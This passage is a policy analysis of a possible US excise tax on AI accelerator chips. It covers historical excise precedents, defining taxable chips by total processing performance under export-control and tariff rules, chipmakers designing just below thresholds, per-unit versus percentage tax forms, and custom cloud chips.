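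These studies are decent evidence that buyers got most of the benefit in 1965, but weak evidence about what an accelerator tax would do to prices. The carmakers had made public promises to Congress, so their behavior may not have been typical. Other factors were also changing car prices. If a $2,500 car would have risen 2 percent in price anyway, that would have hidden $50 of the $75 reduction. Companies may also respond differently to a new tax than to a tax cut. The 1965 studies covered consumer goods sold to millions of people, while Nvidia sells most of its accelerators to a small number of very large companies, for several times what they cost to make. Nvidia could afford to absorb some of the tax, but the studies can't show whether it would.

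### The medical device tax

In 2010 Congress passed a 2.3 percent excise tax on medical devices to help pay for the Affordable Care Act. Manufacturers and importers owed it from January 2013 on products ranging from pacemakers to MRI machines. As with accelerators, the direct buyers were mostly organizations rather than households. The law used the Food and Drug Administration's existing definition of a device, so Congress didn't have to write its own list, but the IRS still had to decide which devices qualified for an exemption for products that consumers usually buy at retail. The final rules came out on December 7, 2012 (Nolan 2013, *The Medical Device Excise Tax*), which left companies less than a month to work out which of their products were taxable before the tax began.

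*The Medical Device Excise Tax* (Gravelle and Lowry, 2015), a Congressional Research Service report, cites a projection that the tax would raise about $38 billion over ten years. The projected net gain was only $29 billion because the tax would reduce revenue from other taxes.

Estimates of the damage done by the medical device tax conflict. In a June 2015 update, the Congressional Research Service estimated that the tax would reduce the industry's output and employment by no more than 0.2 percent, because the rate was low, about half of output was exempt, and patients need treatment whatever a device costs. It expected prices to rise by most of the tax. The Tax Foundation's *New Research Provides More Reasons to Repeal the Medical Device Tax* reports that the tax reduced employment by about 21,800 jobs from 2013 to 2015 and cut research spending by $34 million in 2013.

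In an industry of roughly 400,000 workers, a 0.2 percent loss is about 800 jobs, so the critics' figure of 21,800 is about 27 times as large. That would be more than 5 percent of the workforce, which is hard to believe from a 2.3 percent tax that exempted exports and applied equally to imports. The $34 million research figure is more plausible, and it is small for an industry that spends billions of dollars a year on research. But the Congressional Research Service figure was predicted rather than measured, and it depends on assumptions about how buyers respond to price.

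Even the mild medical device tax proved hard to keep. Congress suspended it for two years in December 2015, then in January 2018 extended the suspension through 2019. With the tax due to return in January 2020, RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Promptly Scrap the Medical Device Tax, Once and For All* (2019) urged a permanent end to it. Congress repealed it that December, after it had applied for three years out of seven. The chip industry has at least as much money for lobbying, so revenue projections for a chip excise that assume ten uninterrupted years are doubtful.

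### Imports and the excise that survived

Importers were a minor concern when Congress designed the older excises. They owed the same tax as domestic manufacturers, but even in 1965 imports made up well under a tenth of new car sales in the United States. A loophole for imported cars would have been unfair to domestic carmakers but would have lost the Treasury little revenue, whereas a similar loophole for accelerators would lose most of the revenue from the tax.

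One big excise on business equipment, the 12 percent federal tax on heavy trucks, survived 1965 and is still in force. Most of the buyers who pay it are businesses. Trucking groups have opposed it for years, and Transport Topics' *House Pursues Repeal of Federal Excise Tax* describes the latest of several repeal bills. The 1965 committee treated the truck tax differently from the tax on business machines because trucks wear out roads and the money went to highways. It kept excises that charged people for something the government provided or that were meant to regulate or discourage a product, and got rid of those that existed only to raise money. A chip excise meant only to raise revenue would resemble the taxes that Congress repealed. It would have a better chance of lasting if it paid for costs that data centers impose on the public, such as new power lines, and Congress could show that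 the chips caused those costs.

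## Defining which chips are taxed

An excise needs a rule that importers can use to determine whether a particular chip is taxable. The old tax on business machines used a list of product names, which led to the IBM dispute. US export controls and the January 2026 tariff use the same number, which anyone can calculate from a data sheet.

### Total processing performance

The number is total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

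TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do each second. In each step, it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each step counts as two operations on data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the inputs. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes different formats comparable. A chip has a TPP of 4,800 if it does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's formats give different totals, the highest one counts.

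Nvidia's H200 shows how a chip's advertised speed can lead to errors in calculating its total processing performance (TPP). The data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The export rule excludes sparsity, so the correct speed is half as large, 1,979 trillion, and the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Using the advertised speed would give 31,664.

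Chipmakers could easily avoid a limit on TPP alone by selling several small chips instead of a big one. The export rules therefore also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimeters. The H100 has the same TPP as its successor, the H200, on a die of 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 19.4. The export controls cover any chip that meets the criteria in at least one row of this table.

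| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

These thresholds alone would cover a lot of ordinary gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 5070, a gaming card that launched at $549, has a TPP of about 1,976 on a 263-square-millimeter die, which gives it a performance density of 7.5. It is exempt under a note in the rule that excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are not designed or marketed for data centers.

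The Bureau of Industry and Security amended the export rules at least three times in 2026, but none of the changes appears to have moved these thresholds. Its January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), lets officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The April rule, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), only gave chip designers more time to apply for approved status. The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals mainly with foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It applies when a data center provides those companies with more than 12 million TPP in total,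 or roughly 760 H200s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The tariff's two bands

The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the proclamation behind the January tariff, sets ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth instead of a minimum. The tariff covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, as well as chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. It also covers servers that contain such chips.

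The figures below come from the manufacturers' published specifications. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | In a tariff band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 NVL | 1,670.5 | 13,364 | 4,800 | No |
| AMD MI300X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 5,300 | No |
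| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| AMD MI300A | 1,961 | 15,688 | 5,300 | No |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 838 | 6,704 | 1,792 | No |

The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, and the H200 is in scope only because its memory is faster. The same is true of AMD's MI325X, which has the same peak speed as the MI300X but faster memory, and more of it (256 gigabytes, up from 192). The B200 is outside the bands because it is too fast.

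White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* infers from the parameters that the government was aiming at certain H200 and MI325X chips on their way to China. The bands target these chips well, but they exclude the H200 NVL, a slower version that fits in ordinary servers, because its TPP is 5 percent too low. If AMD made the MI325X just 1 percent faster, its TPP would be about 21,130, which is above its band's upper limit, and it would be out of scope.

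A general excise couldn't work by taxing only chips within a performance band, because the best chips would go untaxed and a company could escape the tax by improving its product.

### Gaming cards and scientific chips

A tax on every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 would cover the RTX 5090, one of Nvidia's top gaming cards, which launched in January 2025 at $2,000. Its TPP is 6,704, 40 percent above the minimum. Many hobbyists and researchers also use it to run AI models of moderate size.

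The tax would also cover AMD's MI300A, which combines an ordinary processor and a GPU in one package and powers El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps, while AI models usually need only 16 bits or fewer. The MI300A can do about 123 trillion 64-bit matrix operations a second. Multiplying that figure by 64 gives a TPP of roughly 7,850, so the chip would be above the threshold even if it couldn't do the lower-precision arithmetic that AI models use.

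Congress could fix this problem by counting only operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, but that wouldn't exempt the MI300A, because its 8-bit speed gives it almost the same TPP as an H100. The MI300A is both a scientific chip and an AI accelerator, and a buyer's intended use can't be determined from the hardware. A 16-bit limit would exempt only chips built purely for simulation, which few companies make.

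### Four ways to spare them

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. A TPP threshold of 10,000 would exempt the RTX 5090 but still cover the H100, H200 and B200, and each model would need only one calculation. But some data-center hardware would also be exempt, such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, with a TPP of around 8,000. The threshold would also go out of date. Nvidia's top gaming card had a TPP of about 2,270 in 2020, a third of the RTX 5090's, so the next one or two generations could pass 10,000.

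Memory might better separate gaming cards from data-center accelerators, most of which use more expensive memory. A chip could owe tax if its TPP were above 10,000 or its memory bandwidth above 2,500 gigabytes per second. That would exempt the RTX 5090 and catch some slower chips that are good at inference, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. It would miss the original inference chip from Groq, an American company. That chip keeps its data in memory on the processor die, so its bandwidth is zero under the tariff's definition, which counts only separate memory chips.

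A data-center sales test, which the export rules already use, would tax only chips that their makers design or market for data centers. It would exempt the RTX 5090 regardless of its speed, but not the MI300A, which the server maker GIGABYTE advertises as a "data center APU". The test requires little paperwork because the maker files one declaration per model, though what counts as "marketed" is open to dispute. Its main weakness is that companies also put gaming cards in servers. The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 are built around the same die, so the tax would depend on which card Nvidia put it in. Still, the professional card has three times the memory and has typically cost about four times as much. Buyers who already pay that much more probably won't switch to gaming cards because of a 10 percent tax.

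Exemption by certified use depends on what the buyer will do with the chip. It is in principle the most accurate method, because it can treat an MI300A in a physics lab differently from one in an AI company. But somebody has to prove the use, and White & Case point out that the January tariff's instructions didn't specify how importers should do so. Under some older use-based tariff provisions, customs requires importers to keep and submit records of how the goods were actually used. Doing the same for chips would require keeping files for years and occasional audits, and some certificates would still be false or out of date.

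Under a refund system, every buyer pays the tax and exempt buyers claim it back. The government keeps the money unless the buyer proves the exemption. One claim would cover the roughly 44,500 MI300As in the El Capitan supercomputer, but refunds would be impractical for gamers. A 10 percent tax on a $2,000 card is $200, and many people wouldn't bother to claim it. If a million did, and each spent the 29.7 minutes that the Bureau of Industry and Security estimates for one export license application, they would spend a total of 495,000 hours on forms.

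| Method | RTX 5090 bought by a gamer | MI300A bought by a physics lab | Typical errors | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10,000 TPP | Exempt | Taxed | Misses slower data-center chips, and gaming cards catch up | One calculation per model |
| Data-center sales test | Exempt | Taxed | Misses gaming cards in servers | One declaration per model |
| Certified use | Exempt with a certificate | Exempt with a certificate | False or outdated certificates | One certificate per buyer, plus audits |
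| Refund | Taxed, then repaid | Taxed, then repaid | Unclaimed refunds and false claims | One claim per buyer |

A sensible law would probably use the sales test to exempt gaming cards by model. If Congress also wanted to spare scientific users, it could give them refunds, because they are few and buy in bulk. The sales test should have an upper limit, as it does in the export rules, where a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more stays on the control list however its maker markets it. The limit for a tax would have to be higher to keep the RTX 5090 exempt.

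### Designing just below the line

Any threshold gives designers a reason to stay under it, and Nvidia's chips for China show how precisely they can do so. The US export rules of October 2022 covered a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the H100.

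A year later the government dropped the test of connection speed and put in the simpler thresholds of the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also began to require notification for some chips just under the strictest line, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. Nvidia responded with three more chips for China:

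- The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, just below the threshold of 2,400, and a density of 2.9, below 3.2.
- The L20 had a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14, again just below 3.2.
- The L2 had a density of 5.2, which was well into the controlled range, but its TPP of 1,544 was below the 1,600 at which density starts to matter.

The gaming line got the same treatment. The RTX 5090 D, the version for China, has a TPP of 4,750.

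The H20 also shows how a definition can lead a chipmaker to waste resources. Its die was as large as the H100's, but most of the arithmetic capacity was disabled, because spare area lowers the performance density. The H20 was still better at generating text than one would expect from its TPP, because its memory bandwidth was 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export license too.

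The January 2026 rule also discourages such special versions, because a chip made only for China can't qualify for its case-by-case policy. That policy applies only to products that were already on sale in the United States, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

This is strong evidence that designers can hit a target, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a tax. Export controls could shut Nvidia out of the whole Chinese market, so it was worth giving up 85 percent of the H100's speed to keep some of it. A B200 would have to lose 87 percent of its speed to fall below a tax threshold of 4,800, and no designer would accept a loss that large to avoid a 10 percent tax.

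A performance threshold gives designers a reason to slow chips that fall just above it. Suppose buyers pay $1 for each unit of TPP, about what they pay for a B200, and the tax is 10 percent of the price of any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A chip with a TPP of 5,200 sells for $5,200, and the designer keeps $4,680 after tax. If the designer slows it to 4,799, it sells for $4,799 with no tax. The designer earns more by slowing any chip with a TPP between 4,800 and about 5,330, so chips in that range would tend to disappear.

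A rate that rises with performance removes the jump. If the 10 percent applied only to performance above 4,800, the chip at 5,200 would owe $40 and nobody would gain by slowing it. The B200 would owe $3,120 instead of $3,600, so the government would need a slightly higher rate to raise the same money.

But the rising rate rewards splitting a chip into smaller ones, because each chip's first 4,800 units are untaxed. Two chips with half the B200's speed would owe $2,640 in total, saving $480. Under either system, eight chips with a TPP of 4,500 would match a B200's total TPP and owe nothing. Moving data between chips is slower than moving it within one, which limits how far designers would go, but Congress would still want something like the density test to cover small, dense chips. It would then have to accept some wasted silicon, as with the H20. The rising rate looks better if many chips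 sit near the threshold, while a sharp cutoff is easier to run if the threshold falls in a gap between gaming cards and accelerators.

### The objection that no definition holds

Some critics think no definition would work. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) asks what a legislature would count as taxable compute. A GPU training a language model clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a GPU rendering a video game, a laptop running code or a phone correcting spelling does. Albrecht argues that a narrow definition lets companies relabel their computing to avoid the tax, and that a broad one "taxes everything with a processor". Each exemption would also attract lobbyists.

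Several of those examples concern what a processor is doing at a given moment. That is a serious problem for a tax on computing time, but an excise only has to identify the chip. Laptops and phones are also far below the threshold of 4,800 TPP. Microsoft's Copilot+ label requires a laptop to have an AI processor that does 40 trillion operations a second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 320, one-fifteenth of the threshold. Of the examples listed, only gaming GPUs are hard to classify.

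Companies already do this kind of classification. According to White & Case, importers of goods in three broad customs categories, which cover many computers and parts, must declare whether the goods fall under the January tariff, and that depends on TPP and memory bandwidth. Regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile require applicants for AI chip export licenses to state the total TPP of each item. AMD (2026) publishes export-control figures even for its ordinary server processors, which fall under a different formula.

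The government can also check the manufacturer's figures. Under the January export rule, an independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment to China and confirms the TPP and memory bandwidth. The export rules also require a foundry to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-center chip unless an approved or authorized designer vouches for its performance, or the foundry or an approved packaging company attests that its transistor count is low enough, generally below 30 billion. The November rule narrowed those exceptions for some designers. A tax law could adopt the same presumption and tax any advanced processor whose designer hadn't filed its specifications.

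Albrecht is wrong that nobody can write a workable definition, but the A800 and the H20 lend some support to the warning about avoidance. Avoidance near the cutoff would reduce revenue only slightly as long as most accelerator spending went to chips like the B200, whose TPP is more than seven times the export threshold. Albrecht's point about lobbying is stronger, since the tariff's exemptions are broader than anything in its technical definition.

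Keeping the definition current may be harder than writing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security can change an export threshold without advance notice or public comment, but it still took a year to restrict the A800. Congress would normally write a tax definition into law and could take years to revise it, as with the list of business machines. The law could avoid this delay by letting an agency update the thresholds.

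## A fixed amount per chip or a percentage of its price

Congress could charge a fixed dollar amount per chip, a dollar amount per unit of total processing performance (TPP), or a percentage of the chip's price. The first two are specific taxes, and the third is an ad valorem tax. Congress could set all three to produce the same tax on one year's chips, but the amounts would soon differ because accelerators' speed rises much faster than their price.

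For a chip with a TPP of T and a price of P, the taxes work out as follows.

| Tax | Tax per chip | Tax per unit of TPP | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| F dollars per chip | F | F ÷ T | F ÷ P |
| u dollars per unit of TPP | u × T | u | u × T ÷ P |
| A fraction r of the price | r × P | r × P ÷ T | r |

### Three generations of chips

Epoch AI estimates that inflation-adjusted performance per dollar, measured in TPP, has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. In nominal dollars, which a tax law would use, the growth is 45 percent a year. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

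The next table covers three generations of Nvidia's main accelerator, with each tax set at about $3,000 on an H100 in 2023. The H100 price comes from Epoch AI. The GB300, an upgraded Blackwell, is priced at $43,000, near the middle of the $38,000 to $49,000 range in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The price of the new Rubin chip is a Morgan Stanley estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. The TPP figures for the two newer chips are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity.

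| | H100 (2023) | GB300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $30,000 | $43,000 | $55,000 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 60,000 | 140,000 |
| Flat tax of $3,000 | $3,000 (10% of price) | $3,000 (7%) | $3,000 (5.5%) |
| Tax of 19 cents per unit of TPP | $3,008 (10%) | $11,400 (27%) | $26,600 (48%) |
| Tax of 10 percent | $3,000 (10%) | $4,300 (10%) | $5,500 (10%) |
| Flat tax, per 1,000 TPP | $189 | $50 | $21 |
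| TPP tax, per 1,000 TPP | $190 | $190 | $190 |
| 10 percent tax, per 1,000 TPP | $189 | $72 | $39 |

The TPP tax grows from a tenth of the chip's price to almost half in three years, without any vote to raise it. The newest chips have improved faster than the average chip purchased, so the tax would grow more slowly on Epoch AI's average trend, from 10 percent of the price to 21 percent after two years and 64 percent after five. It would exceed the price early in the seventh year.

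The flat tax becomes lighter as chips get larger, especially per unit of computing. A buyer who wanted 1.4 million TPP would owe $30,000 on 10 Rubins but $267,000 on the equivalent 89 H100s. A flat tax therefore favors buying fewer, larger chips. It is hardest on small, cheap chips like Amazon's Trainium2, where the tax would equal 75 percent of the roughly $4,000 each chip costs Amazon to procure.

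A flat tax also requires a rule about what counts as one chip. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting each package's two dies separately, so the company had shipped 3 million packages. Lockwood notes that Nvidia also announced it would name its Rubin racks for their 144 dies, then went back to 72, the number of packages. A tax of $3,000 per chip would come to $432,000 per rack if each die counted as a chip and $216,000 if each package did. Taxing packages is simpler, but it rewards designers for putting more dies in each one.

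The percentage tax stays the same share of the price, so its revenue keeps up with spending. But the tax on 1,000 units of TPP falls from $189 to $39. If buyers bore the whole 10 percent tax and prices kept falling on the average trend, they would pay what computing cost about three months earlier, which is a small setback for an AI developer.

A specific tax also takes a larger share of the price of rival chips that sell for less per unit of computing performance. Epoch AI puts AMD's MI300X at $12,500, and its TPP of 20,919 is higher than the H100's. At 19 cents per unit of TPP, the tax on the MI300X would be $3,975, or 32 percent of its price, compared with 10 percent for the H100.

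### A seller with high margins

If many companies sold identical chips at cost, the form of the tax wouldn't matter much, because any flat tax would have an equivalent percentage with the same effect on prices, sales and revenue. But Nvidia sells well above cost. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it reported a gross margin of 73.4 percent, so production costs took only about 27 cents of each dollar of sales.

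Daniel Suits and Richard Musgrave showed in 1955 that when a monopolist sells the good, a percentage tax can raise the same revenue as a fixed tax per unit while buyers pay a lower price. According to Myles, Knut Wicksell had shown this in 1896 for a monopolist whose cost per unit is constant.

The reason is clearest in Wicksell's case. Suppose a chip costs C to make and sells for P, and the government takes a fraction r of the price. The seller's profit per chip is

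(1 − r) × P − C = (1 − r) × (P − C ÷ (1 − r))

The right-hand side is the profit of a company whose production cost has risen to C ÷ (1 − r) and that gives up a fraction r of its profit. Giving up a fixed fraction of profit doesn't change the most profitable price, so only the higher cost raises the price. If a chip costs $10,000 to make, a 10 percent tax has the same effect on its price as a $1,111 increase in production cost, while a flat $3,000 tax has the same effect as a $3,000 increase.

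In an invented example, a monopolist makes chips for $10,000 each, sells 25,000 of them at $35,000 each, and loses 1,000 sales for every $1,000 it adds to the price. Percentage tax rates apply to the price the buyer pays.

| Tax | Buyer's price | Chips sold | Tax revenue | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $35,000 | 25,000 | None | $625 million |
| $3,000 per chip | $36,500 | 23,500 | $70.5 million | $552.3 million |
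| 10 percent | $35,556 | 24,444 | $86.9 million | $537.8 million |
| 23.1 percent | $36,500 | 23,500 | $197.9 million | $424.8 million |

The 10 percent tax raises more money than the flat tax and increases the price by only about a third as much. A 23.1 percent tax results in the same buyer's price and number of chips as the flat tax, but the government collects almost three times as much, with the additional money coming out of the seller's profit. *Unit Versus Ad Valorem Taxes* states that, in general, profit and revenue add up to the same total under two equivalent taxes. Here that total is about $623 million.

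These amounts depend on the invented demand and the high margin. For a server assembler whose costs are 90 percent of its price, a 10 percent tax and a flat tax of the same size both act like a cost increase of 10 percent of the price.

Nvidia has competitors and doesn't charge every customer the same price, but neither fact overturns the result. Delipalla and Keen (1991), in *The Comparison Between Ad Valorem and Specific Taxation under Imperfect Competition*, found that a percentage tax is also better for consumers when a few companies share a market. *Excise Tax on a Non-Uniform Pricing Monopoly* extends the monopoly result to a seller that charges buyers different prices. Uncertainty is a more serious complication, since both the costs of accelerators and the demand for them are uncertain. Wang, Chou and Keng, in *Reexamining Ad Valorem and Specific Taxation under Uncertainty*, show that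 a fixed tax per unit may be better when costs are uncertain, though a percentage tax is better when demand is uncertain.

The case for a percentage also assumes that the government wants to raise revenue while reducing sales as little as possible. Someone who wanted companies to buy less computing would prefer the flat tax in the example, because it cuts sales by 1,500 chips instead of 556.

### What the tax does to chip design

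In 1976 the economist Yoram Barzel argued that a tax per item encourages higher quality. A $5 tax on each bottle of wine raises the price of a $10 bottle to $15 and a $20 bottle to $25, so the better wine no longer costs twice as much. A percentage tax doesn't change the ratio between the two prices.

Evidence from wine and gasoline supports Barzel. In *Do Taxes Produce Better Wine?*, Ljunge (2011) found that per-unit taxes significantly increased the market share of high-quality wine in the United States, while percentage taxes had no significant effect. *Excise Taxation and Product Quality* found that per-unit taxes increased the shares of premium and mid-grade gasoline. Barzel had looked for the effect in gasoline and did not find it.

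A flat tax per chip would encourage every kind of improvement in quality, including speed. A tax on total processing performance (TPP) would encourage only improvements that TPP leaves out, such as those in memory, networking and energy efficiency. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but the TPP tax on both would be the same. Because memory matters so much for inference, useful AI work could grow faster than TPP. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, by Ibarra, Shan, Nishball and others (2026), reports that early Rubin systems run one language model at 5 times the performance per dollar of the first Blackwell racks. Between the same two generations, TPP per dollar of chip price rose by a factor of only about 2.4. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on a poor proxy for harm can be too low for some activities and too high for others, and a TPP tax has that weakness.

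Designers could also reduce the tax by dropping arithmetic that buyers don't need. The GB300's TPP of 60,000 comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers its TPP would be 40,000, and the tax at 19 cents would be $3,800 lower. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) that AI companies were not yet known to use the 4-bit speed to train large models. A TPP tax would give Nvidia a reason to sell those customers a version without fast 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia already makes trade-offs of this kind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, Blackwell Ultra raised 4-bit speed by half over Blackwell but cut 8-bit integer speed by 93 percent. Nvidia would have less room to do this with Rubin, because its TPP is 140,000 in both the 4-bit and 8-bit formats.

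A percentage tax discourages quality a little. At 10 percent, a designer that spends $1,000 on better memory has to charge $1,111 more to recover it. Delipalla and Keen (2006), in *Product Quality and the Optimal Structure of Commodity Taxes*, find that the case for percentage taxes is weaker when companies can change quality. *Relative Efficiency of AD Valorem and Unit Taxes* concludes that the better form depends on how buyers value quality, and that the percentage is better in what it calls the "lightbulb" case. Accelerators resemble light bulbs in that one good unit can replace several ordinary ones. Because Nvidia's margins are so high, the monopoly argument for a percentage probably outweighs the quality argument against it.

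### Shifting the price to other parts of the rack

A percentage tax requires a price for the accelerator alone, but most buyers of Nvidia's best chips pay for a whole rack. A Rubin rack contains 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors, along with networking, memory and storage. The accelerators make up only about half of the rack's price.

Nvidia also sells the ordinary processors, much of the networking and some of the software, so it could lower the price of the taxed part and raise the prices of the others. If it cut the Rubin's price from $55,000 to $45,000 and added $10,000 per accelerator to the rest of the bill, the buyer would pay the same total before tax. The tax would drop by $1,000 per chip, which is $72,000 per rack, or $72 million on 1,000 racks.

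Some ways of shifting the price would be easy to catch. There is one ordinary processor for every two accelerators, so moving the whole $10,000 per accelerator onto the processors would raise their price from $5,000 to $25,000. A shift into software would also stand out. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's software and cloud revenue at about $2 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $100 billion for all its computing products, so moving a tenth of the computing revenue into software would multiply software revenue by six. A shift into networking would be harder to detect, because networking was already 18 percent of data-center revenue in one recent quarter.

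When a chip is sold as part of a rack, a percentage tax requires working out how much of the rack's price is for the chip. The usual method is to divide the total in proportion to what each part sells for separately, but Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks, so there are few separate sales to compare. Published estimates of rack prices vary too much to settle a dispute. HSBC puts a GB300 rack at $3 million and Morgan Stanley at about $4 million, while a source told Tom's Hardware $6 million to $6.5 million. The tax agency would need Nvidia's contracts, including any discounts on other products. A tax on total processing performance (TPP) avoids the problem because a chip's performance doesn't depend on its price.

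Congress could combine the two forms, as European countries do with cigarettes, and charge 10 percent of the price or 3 cents per unit of TPP, whichever is greater. A Rubin would owe at least $4,200, so Nvidia would gain nothing by declaring a price below $42,000. The H100's minimum would be only $475. The minimum would limit price shifting on new chips without adding to the tax on most older ones, but Congress would have to cut the 3-cent rate regularly to keep the minimum below the percentage tax as chips improved.

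### Keeping the rate up to date

Congress rarely updates taxes set at a fixed amount per unit. It left the federal gasoline tax at 18.4 cents a gallon from 1993 through 2025, while consumer prices more than doubled. A fixed tax per chip would lose value in the same way. Indexing it to inflation would help only a little, because the price of Nvidia's main accelerator rose 83 percent between the H100 and the Rubin.

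A TPP tax needs indexing in the opposite direction. To stay at 10 percent of the average price, the rate would have to fall by about 31 percent a year. The trend is too irregular for Congress to write those cuts into the law in advance. A schedule starting at 19 cents in 2023 would have set the rate at 13.1 cents in 2024, only 7 percent of the H100's price that year, and at 6.2 cents in 2026, 16 percent of the Rubin's price. Estimates of the trend also change. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman 2024) gave Epoch AI's estimate as of October 2024, and a schedule based on it would have taxed the Rubin at 22 percent of its price.

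A better index would use actual sales. Each year the tax agency would divide the total companies had paid for taxable chips by the chips' total TPP and set the new rate at 10 percent of the result. Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025 give an average of about 71 cents per unit of TPP, so the rate would be 7.1 cents. Only a company large enough to move the average, as Nvidia is, could cut its tax much by shifting prices within a rack. A new generation of chips would still be taxed too heavily at first. The tax on a Rubin would be about $10,000, or 18 percent of its price, until Rubin sales entered the calculation.

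Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year, so reviewing the rate every five years would be too slow. If the rate were cut every January, buyers would have a reason to delay December orders. Quarterly cuts would be smaller, giving buyers less reason to wait. A percentage tax needs no scheduled cuts, but it changes with the price of parts. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports a forecast that the memory in Rubin chips will triple in price to $53 a gigabyte in 2027. A Rubin has 288 gigabytes, so if Nvidia passed on only the added cost, a 10 percent tax would rise by about $1,000 per chip, even though the chip would be no faster.

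## Chips that cloud companies design for their own use

Many of the world's AI accelerators are never put up for sale, so they have no market price on which to charge a percentage tax. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design accelerators mainly for their own data centers. The only invoice for such a chip may come from the company that helped make it, for a fraction of what a similar chip would sell for.

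### Who designs, makes and owns them

Google has used its own TPUs for more than a decade. Amazon's main accelerator is Trainium, which does inference as well as training. Microsoft's is Maia, and Meta's is MTIA. TSMC manufactures all four. The cloud company often hires a design partner to turn its plans into a layout that a foundry can manufacture. The partner may also buy the wafers. Broadcom, an American chip company, is a design partner for Google and Meta.

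Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, so Google's and Amazon's own chips together supply less than 40 percent. Because of its TPUs, Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. Epoch AI doesn't count Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA chips because those companies make far fewer chips. The figures for Amazon's Trainium chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are the least certain because they rely mostly on indirect evidence.

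Other companies now rent or buy some of these chips. Amazon had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic at one Indiana site by October 2025, and it has agreed to supply OpenAI with 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Amazon still owns those chips and rents out their use. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google sells TPUs as hardware, though it keeps most of them. Some TPUs already run in Meta's data centers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers as it adds TPU 8tx* that Google's chip business had almost 100 customers by November 2026, but that the prices of its two newest models were unknown. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's computing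 commitments involve them.

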